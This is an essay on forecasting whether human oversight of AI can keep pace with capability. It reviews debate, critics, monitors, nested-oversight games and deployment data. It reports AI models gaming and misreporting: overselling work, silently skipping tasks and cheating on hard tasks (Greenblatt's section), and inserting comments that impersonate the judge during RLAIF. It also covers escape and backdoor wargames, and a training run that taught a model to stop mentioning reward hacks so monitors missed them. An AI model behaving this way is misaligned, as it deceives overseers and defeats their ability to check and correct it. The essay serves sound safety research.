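# Can human oversight of AI keep pace with capability growth? Forecasts, scenarios and how far to trust them

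## What is being forecast, and why the question is hard

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is people's ability to tell whether an AI system's work and conduct are acceptable, and to correct them when they are not. Most oversight today is ordinary checking, in which someone reads an answer, runs a program, or stops an automated process that has gone wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework developed from a seminar that included computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, treats oversight as one safety layer within a larger system, because human checking cannot deal with every risk.

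A human check on AI only works if the person can recognise bad work. Scalable oversight refers to methods, usually AI-assisted, that are meant to keep oversight reliable when a system is more capable than its human overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions from the literature. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote about supervising systems that might outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. These are different problems, and overseers may well run out of attention to check AI systems' work before they become unable to understand it.

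The worry behind both is that a system might be misaligned and that nobody would notice in time. A misaligned system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. The extreme outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back.

### An ordinary case: reviewing code

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the change as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves or rejects it. If an AI system wrote the change, but it is thirty lines long and the reviewer knows that part of the program, she can review it much as she would a colleague's. She can follow each line, think of an input that might break it, and try that input. Her verdict is close to what researchers call ground truth, a judgement reliable enough to measure other judgements against.

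A reviewer who could understand any line of a three-thousand-line change still cannot read every line when another change that size arrives the same day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In public projects run by AI developers, Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but the rate also fell by more than half on changes with no detectable AI involvement. That suggests reviewers are stretched, although many of those changes may have involved AI use that left no trace.

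Difficulty is a separate problem for oversight. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision that was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written rather than human-written made no statistically supported difference.

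That seems inconsistent with what reviewers report about themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. The share who said they would block a change over unresolved doubts was 19% for human-written code and 44% for AI-written code. I would be wary of treating those answers as a forecast of behaviour because, unlike the experiment, the survey measured intentions rather than decisions.

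Other work falls outside the reviewer's expertise. Say the change alters how a company trains its next AI model, and no one yet knows what a good result would look like. She can read the change and it looks right, but she has no further test to apply. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls tasks like this "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Training can make the problem worse, because developers train away the mistakes that reviewers catch, and those that remain are disproportionately the ones reviewers miss.

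The natural remedy is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), argues for this in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His general principle is that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming it is fairly easy if a second model points to the line and supplies the input that triggers the bug.

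It is less clear how far the principle holds in practice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Better assistants may do better. People are already dropping out of some reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the AI-written pull requests with a recorded review in popular projects.

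### The methods on which forecasts turn

Training on human feedback is the baseline. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Leike expects this to start failing when tasks become too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not settle the question alone could still pick the honest side.

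In recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on tasks they can check unaided, use it to check harder tasks, train a stronger assistant on those, and repeat. Leike acknowledges that the weak point is knowing when to trust an assistant whose work people cannot check directly.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model. The supervisor will make mistakes, and researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the supervisor intended instead of copying those mistakes. They can test this now by using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

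AI monitors watch a system at work and flag what looks wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's automated code reviewer as one of several kinds of monitor; others examine a model's written reasoning, actions or internal activity.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends work on debate and on giving weaker overseers more computing power, but adds that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

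### Irving's phase shift

Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that present successes will carry over. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicts a "phase shift" as AI passes human level. All the evidence available today comes from AI below that level, where people can usually tell when a model has done something wrong and supply the correct feedback. Above it, models increasingly supply the feedback that trains them and their successors. If the models are good enough by then, each round of training may improve behaviour further, but if they are slightly off, their errors may compound.

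Irving's analogy is the board game Go. A program trained for long enough against one opponent of fixed strength learns whatever beats that opponent, including bad habits that lose badly to a strong player. A human overseer is also an opponent of fixed strength. He also describes a DeepMind team that trained a model called Sparrow to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

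The methods above also face this problem. Irving says current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, so debate experiments do not yet test the kind of debate a superintelligent system could conduct. He also points to obfuscated arguments, which are false but so tangled that even an honest opponent cannot find the flaw.

The phase shift should apply only to tasks that lack an independent check on the result. Leike observes that superhuman chess programs do not pose this difficulty, because anyone can see who won. With a check like that, people can keep giving correct feedback even when a system performs well above human level. A system may reach the phase shift on some tasks years before others.

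Researchers also disagree about whether anyone needs to oversee the far side of Irving's line directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that developers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field, and the model could then take on the harder problem. This moves the decisive check back to the near side of the line, but it helps only if people can tell good alignment research from bad, and reviewers do poorly on fuzzy tasks of this kind.

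Measurement has the same problem. Leike wants test tasks that are real, are too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a known right answer, but these requirements are hard to meet together. His workaround is to take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version. The test measures whether an assistant helps them find the flaw. An audience member objected that an assistant might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike conceded that this could be hard to rule out.

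### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether oversight will "work" may have any of three questions in mind. It is worth giving them names.

The gap question is how often an overseer succeeds at a given capability gap, meaning how much stronger the overseen system is than its overseer. Engels and colleagues studied oversight in this form in 2025, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The question involves no dates, and experiments can answer it for the gaps researchers can create.

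Maja Trębacz of OpenAI, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, defines scalable oversight as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Predicting whether oversight will keep pace requires forecasting both trends, and therefore research budgets, competition between companies, and how long companies will wait for a safety method before training the next model. Even if a method works as well as its experiments suggested, oversight can still fall behind if AI capabilities grow faster.

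The takeover question is whether the world avoids AI takeover, which depends only partly on oversight. Systems that nobody can supervise might behave well anyway, lack the means to seize control, or never be built because governments stopped their development. Takeover could also happen if oversight works at four companies but fails at a fifth.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives different answers to the three questions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. AI help was useful because there was so much to read, but the work was not fundamentally beyond human oversight. That is a favourable answer to the gap question for the models of that time. He also thought that oversight based on behaviour was very likely to get harder as models improved,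 which is a pessimistic answer on pace unless other methods make up the difference. In September 2026, Axios reported his view that the odds of human extinction within a decade exceed 10%. These views are consistent, but a reader who saw only one of them could take him for an optimist or a pessimist.

### What the percentages mean

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone with a 30% credence in rain tomorrow would regard a bet at those odds as fair. A credence can be given without counting past cases, and for AI takeover there are none to count. A conditional probability is a credence in one thing, assuming another is true, such as the probability of takeover if oversight fails.

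Take an invented forecaster, Maria. She gives 90% to a monitor catching a sabotaged code change from a model slightly stronger than itself. She gives only 30% to oversight keeping pace all the way to superintelligence. If it does keep pace, she puts takeover at 2%. If it does not, she says 20%, because she thinks the systems may turn out benign or governments may step in. Her overall probability of takeover weights each case by how likely she thinks it is:

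0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.146, or about 15%.

So Maria says 90%, 30% and 15%, and she is perfectly consistent. (The first two are chances of success and the last a chance of disaster, which is another easy way to misread such lists.)

Her colleague Tom agrees with all her figures except the chance of takeover if oversight fails to keep pace, which he puts at 70%. His total is 0.006 + 0.49, or about 50%. This is more than three times Maria's total, even though they agree about oversight. We therefore can't infer a forecast of oversight from a probability of takeover. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, while disclaiming precision, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of it comes from doubts about oversight.

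Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If Maria gives 20% to each of fifty separate events, about ten should occur; if twenty-five do, her 20% was far too low. Testing calibration requires many resolved forecasts. Experiments on the gap question can provide hundreds, and the pace question might provide a few each year, but the takeover question will resolve once at most. Maria gave an 85% chance of no takeover during the forecast period, and Tom gave 50%. If the period ended without one, the result would favour her forecast over his by only 1.7 to 1.

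## Experiments that measure oversight as the capability gap widens

Measuring how oversight changes with the capability gap requires a range of overseers, a range of systems to oversee, and a common scale for both. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, got all three by having language models play games against each other. One model plays Houdini and tries to get past oversight, while another, usually weaker, plays the Guard and tries to stop it. The fourteen models ranged from a small open Llama model to the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT in early 2025, and almost all played both roles in every game.

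### Four games

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and five are villagers, who serve as the Guards. The Mafia eliminates a villager each night, and each day the players talk and vote somebody out. The Guards win by voting out the Mafia.

In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposing answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard judges the debate and wins by picking the right answer.

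In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output on one particular input. The Guard reads the program five times, says each time whether it contains anything hidden, and the majority answer is its verdict.

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. Houdini plays the company's AI and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and, after five rounds, judges whether the AI escaped.

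Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A rating means nothing on its own, but the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins 50% of games when its rating equals its opponent's, about 76% when it is 200 points ahead, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

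Each model gets two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The researchers plotted these ratings against general capability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The researchers expected game skill to plateau at both low and high capability, and assumed that it rises in a straight line in between. At the low end, a player is so weak that a little more capability doesn't help, as with toddlers playing chess. At the high end, there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. When the researchers tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, both plateaus appeared, with some scatter among the weaker models. For the four oversight games, they kept a plateau only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

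The slopes of these lines matter most for oversight, because they show which side gains more as models improve. In Mafia, both sides improved, but Guards improved faster. In Wargames, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Debate looked similar on three of the four question sets, while on the fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

In Backdoor Code, by contrast, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did. But they started well behind, and even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly beat a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at getting them past the Guard. We should therefore be careful about extrapolating this trend, since the gains would end once a model produced a working backdoor every time.

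### Checking in steps

A chain of models may be able to oversee a much stronger model when a single weaker model can't do so reliably. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, people treat the stronger model as trusted and use it to check the next. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier but increase the number of checks, and Engels and colleagues require every check to succeed.

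An invented example shows how this trade-off works. Say the system we want to oversee is 400 points above our first trusted model. One extra point of general capability adds one point of game skill in either role. The game also favours the Guard, who would have a 400-point lead over a Houdini of equal general capability. With a total gap g, a built-in advantage a, and n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

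P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n

With one step, the gap cancels the advantage and the Guard has an even chance. With two steps, each gap is only 200 points, which leaves the Guard 200 points ahead and gives it a 76% chance of winning each check. It has to win both, so its overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Guard's remaining lead | Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all |
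|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here, because with more steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the easier checks. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, splitting the gap would lower the success rate from 9% with one step to 6% with two. If we keep the advantage but double the gap to 800 points, the best plan takes four steps and succeeds only 33% of the time.

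Engels and colleagues did the same calculation with the lines they had fitted to the real games, choosing the best number of steps for each game. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates generally fall as the gap widens further.

Debate's score of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. A player acting at random almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher score isn't evidence that it is four or five times as safe as the alternatives.

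### Why these are not forecasts

First, the estimates go beyond the data. The strongest model in the study was 274 points above the weakest, so any chain that spans 400 points relies on models nobody tested. The calculation assumes the fitted lines stay straight and never plateau. The scale is also only a proxy, since Arena ratings measure which answers people like, and people can like an answer for its tone or layout.

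The games are also much simpler than the work they represent. Engels and colleagues point out that their backdoors are often obvious to humans, and that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They used fixed prompts to tell models to act as adversaries instead of training them for the role, partly because they couldn't retrain the commercial models. A system that had learned to evade oversight over a long training run might do much better than these Houdinis.

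Other simplifications make the estimates look too pessimistic. Every Houdini is trying to win, so the percentages measure how often oversight fails if the overseen system is working against it, not how likely that is. The amount of checking also stays the same however strong Houdini gets. A developer who was worried about a new model could run more checks, combine several kinds of monitor, or decide not to deploy it.

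Finally, the formula treats the steps as independent and counts a single failure anywhere in the chain as total failure. In practice, a later check might catch what an earlier one missed. But one failure could also make the next more likely, because a model that wrongly passed one check would then be in charge of the next.

Engels and colleagues hope that the method will eventually produce real risk estimates. They suggest running it on more realistic tasks to estimate the chance that a powerful AI escapes human control. They call this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton's reputed estimate of the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They note that the risk accumulates if developers have to repeat the exercise. With a 10% chance of irreversible failure each time, the chance of keeping control falls below half after seven rounds. For now,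 the comparison of slopes seems more useful to me than the percentages, because it shows that some kinds of oversight may get easier as models improve while others get harder.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

None of these games tests the most serious known weakness of debate. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found it in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, which they described in *Debate update* in 2020. People argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers let opponents cross-examine them about what they had meant.

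They could not find a fix for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that one of the many steps must be faulty. The dishonest debater replies that a capable opponent would be able to point to any mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that a number like this has smaller factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it has none, and argues that there is no factor below some number X and none above it either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to know something about where the factors are to say which. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than proving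 they exist. They thought the physics arguments were much harder to tell apart from honest ones.)

The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. When the researchers began to map out two honest arguments, they reached around 30 claims with less than half the structure filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

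Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem could affect any form of scalable oversight and that there is still no good solution. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) narrows the problem by changing what each debater does. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

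Bob no longer has to find the mistake. If Alice has hidden a flaw that she can't locate herself, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show which of those probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, using a comparable amount of computation.

However, Alice can now lose even when she is right. Suppose an honest argument has thirty independent steps that must all hold. If Bob gives each step a 96% probability, the conclusion gets only 29%. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument with many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition even if one or two of them are weak.

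When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. This is the safer mistake, but it may rule out a lot of useful work, and we don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

There is also very little evidence on whether AI systems can learn to debate like this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover's reward mostly stayed at or below zero. They conclude that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to ordinary training, and that this isn't merely a matter of scale. I don't think the experiment can show that, because their models often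 failed to break a claim into related parts, a basic skill that larger models have. Guan and Hou also say they did not test obfuscation itself.

### Debate in front of people and AI judges

Experiments with simpler kinds of debate have given mixed results for years. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and helped much less when everyone had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offered some encouragement, reporting that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained.

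The largest recent study with human judges is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

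This is a real gain, though 57.6% is still close to chance. The debate group started well below 50%, so some of the improvement could have come from people abandoning bad guesses and guessing again. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

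The results for AI judges were less consistent than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had far fewer errors for debate to correct than people did. Carro and colleagues also told some models to start from a false belief, but a model that sticks to that belief may only be following its instructions.

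### AI critics

Even a short debate may be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic, in which the first model defended its answer.

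The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. In those pairs, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by about 14 to 16 points, although one gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In one of the successful pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. This is evidence against the expectation that debate stops working once the judge can no longer do the task.

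In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking for both problems before relying on a critic. That is sensible, but comparing the critic with the judge requires tasks with known answers, and oversight matters most on tasks without them.

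They also found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the method takes less work. This fits Irving's complaint that models can't yet sustain the long debates the theory relies on.

Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques also helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries and code, although some critiques described problems that didn't exist. The 2022 study found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps up therefore depends on whether models' skill at criticising grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their work.

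AI systems can also work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of AI consultants. It would be useful if cooperation worked best for the weakest judges, but cooperation also makes the judge rely more on the two systems not agreeing on something false.

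### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

So far the judge has only assessed answers. In training, a model gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge rewards, and it may learn to earn high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether debate helps with this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the scores used in training. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could tell when it was fooled.

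This is close to weak-to-strong training, except that the weaker model scores the stronger one's own attempts instead of labelling examples for it.

Without debate, the model's scores kept rising while its answers eventually got worse. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not decline.

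The best accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, yet it helped train a model well beyond its own level. I think stable accuracy during training matters more than the extra two points, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop.

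When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, reward hacking came sooner, but letting the first model reply to the critic made up for much of the damage. An extra round of debate like this had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned during training to mislead people might be much harder to correct.

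In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They discuss a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to do this even as the answers became more accurate.

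These experiments all used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to spot on subjective tasks. Even in mathematics, training the critic to inform the judge was difficult. The critic learned fairly well to say whether solutions were correct when the researchers trained it to do that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

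## What deployed systems show about oversight today

Kenton and colleagues could tell when a model had fooled its judge because they had the answer to every maths problem. Companies that deploy AI have no answer key for most of its output. They have logs of how often people intervene, complaints from users, and the accidents that come to light. These records are relevant because they show how capability and oversight change over the same months, but most are about as consistent with oversight keeping pace as with it falling behind.

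### How much of the work people still steer

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, finish delegated research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so the increase may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

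Agents' performance differs greatly between jobs, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. Checking a training run is a modest kind of oversight, so people have already delegated some oversight to AI agents.

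Optimists can point out that agents still failed or needed help on more than half of even the shorter tasks, and pessimists that the share completed unaided doubled in seven months. Neither figure measures oversight, because people intervene both when an agent is stuck and when they notice it going wrong. Better agents get stuck less often, so interventions will fall as capability rises even if the quality of checking stays the same. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's figures from September, reports that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. That could be because supervisors were attentive or because agents needed a lot of rescuing.

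The volume of work is easier to interpret. The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day, counting eight hours as a workday, after an elevenfold increase. Suppose a researcher spends half her own day checking what her agents did. She has 240 minutes for about 46 hours of agent activity, or roughly five minutes per hour. Before the increase, the same half-day would have given her almost an hour for each hour. (Agents spend some of that time waiting for programs to finish, which needs no review, so the real squeeze is probably milder.)

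OpenAI's researchers seem to be reading their agents' output, since in interviews they criticised the agents' research judgement and used the phrase "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents are moving from carrying out experiments to proposing them, reviewers will have to make more of the fuzzy judgements that people make badly.

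Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By the company's count, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The definition includes supervision, but the figure doesn't measure how good the supervision was. It also rests partly on ratings that Claude produced.

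At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved in the parts that AI is automating. This doesn't establish that Google is handing over work more slowly than OpenAI, because Google's figure covers code changes and OpenAI's covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The choice of measure also matters within Google. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated three quarters of the company's new code by April, subject to engineers' approval, which involves much less human work than steering a change.

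Google's account also shifted within weeks. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The safety report's "no significant acceleration" and the interview's "a major factor" probably address different questions for different audiences, though a lot may have changed after October. A forecaster who bases an estimate of pace on either phrase should also see how the estimate changes with the other.

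METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that estimate is right, oversight had to keep up with capabilities that were growing almost twice as fast as before. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

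### Work that looks better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives models very hard tasks and lets them work on their own for long stretches. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he writes that they often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He adds that on very hard tasks they also cheat fairly often, without making this clear in their reports.

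Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper on language models and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so. Yet when he asks a model directly whether it followed all of its instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. Greenblatt hasn't seen clear, deliberate lying, and he doesn't think these models are carrying out a hidden plan. He guesses that training has rewarded the appearance of success, because whoever grades a hard-to-check task can only reward what they can see.

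Greenblatt says that having a second model review the work helps on fairly simple cases, but it fails in several ways on harder ones. A model that appoints its own reviewers sometimes gives them instructions that make the review more lenient. Misleading write-ups convince reviewers, occasionally even when Greenblatt has told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that occurred. Reviewers' scores can also be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, because a run that cheats and exaggerates achieves less but looks better. This is a bad sign for oversight that relies on AI critics, although none of it happened under the adversarial training that Kenton and colleagues used.

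Greenblatt's experience may not generalise. He worked mostly with two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and pushed them close to their limits. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see these problems much less. There is some reason for optimism about human oversight in the fact that he found all of these problems himself. But he is an expert who went looking for them, and he often thought a project was going well and only later realised it wasn't.

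He also found the models noticeably worse than he had expected from their system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Redwood Research's post attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own tests. He thinks something else also contributes, possibly commercial pressure to understate problems. Forecasts based only on system cards would carry over any bias behind this gap.

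Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would disappear almost completely. Both estimates assume tasks as hard for the models of the time, and as hard to check, as his own were in April. He expected much less progress where people can't see the problem, and thought similar misbehaviour very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and a quick look can't settle the question.

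### A penalty that taught silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors that read this reasoning can catch much more cheating than monitors that see only actions and results. This makes reading a model's reasoning one of the best oversight tools available, but it works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's technical report. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share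 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

We can roughly estimate how this affects a monitor by assuming that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, to 126 at the end. We also assume that the monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others.

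| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned, so caught | 89 | 80 |
| Unmentioned, so missed | 11 | 46 |

The model is cheating more and the number of missed shortcuts has quadrupled, but the monitor's count falls by about a tenth. A developer who saw only that count would conclude that the model had improved.

Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The company found a way to damage its own means of monitoring models and told its competitors, which is a point in favour of oversight. It is less reassuring that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and that Google measured the damage by going back over an existing run.

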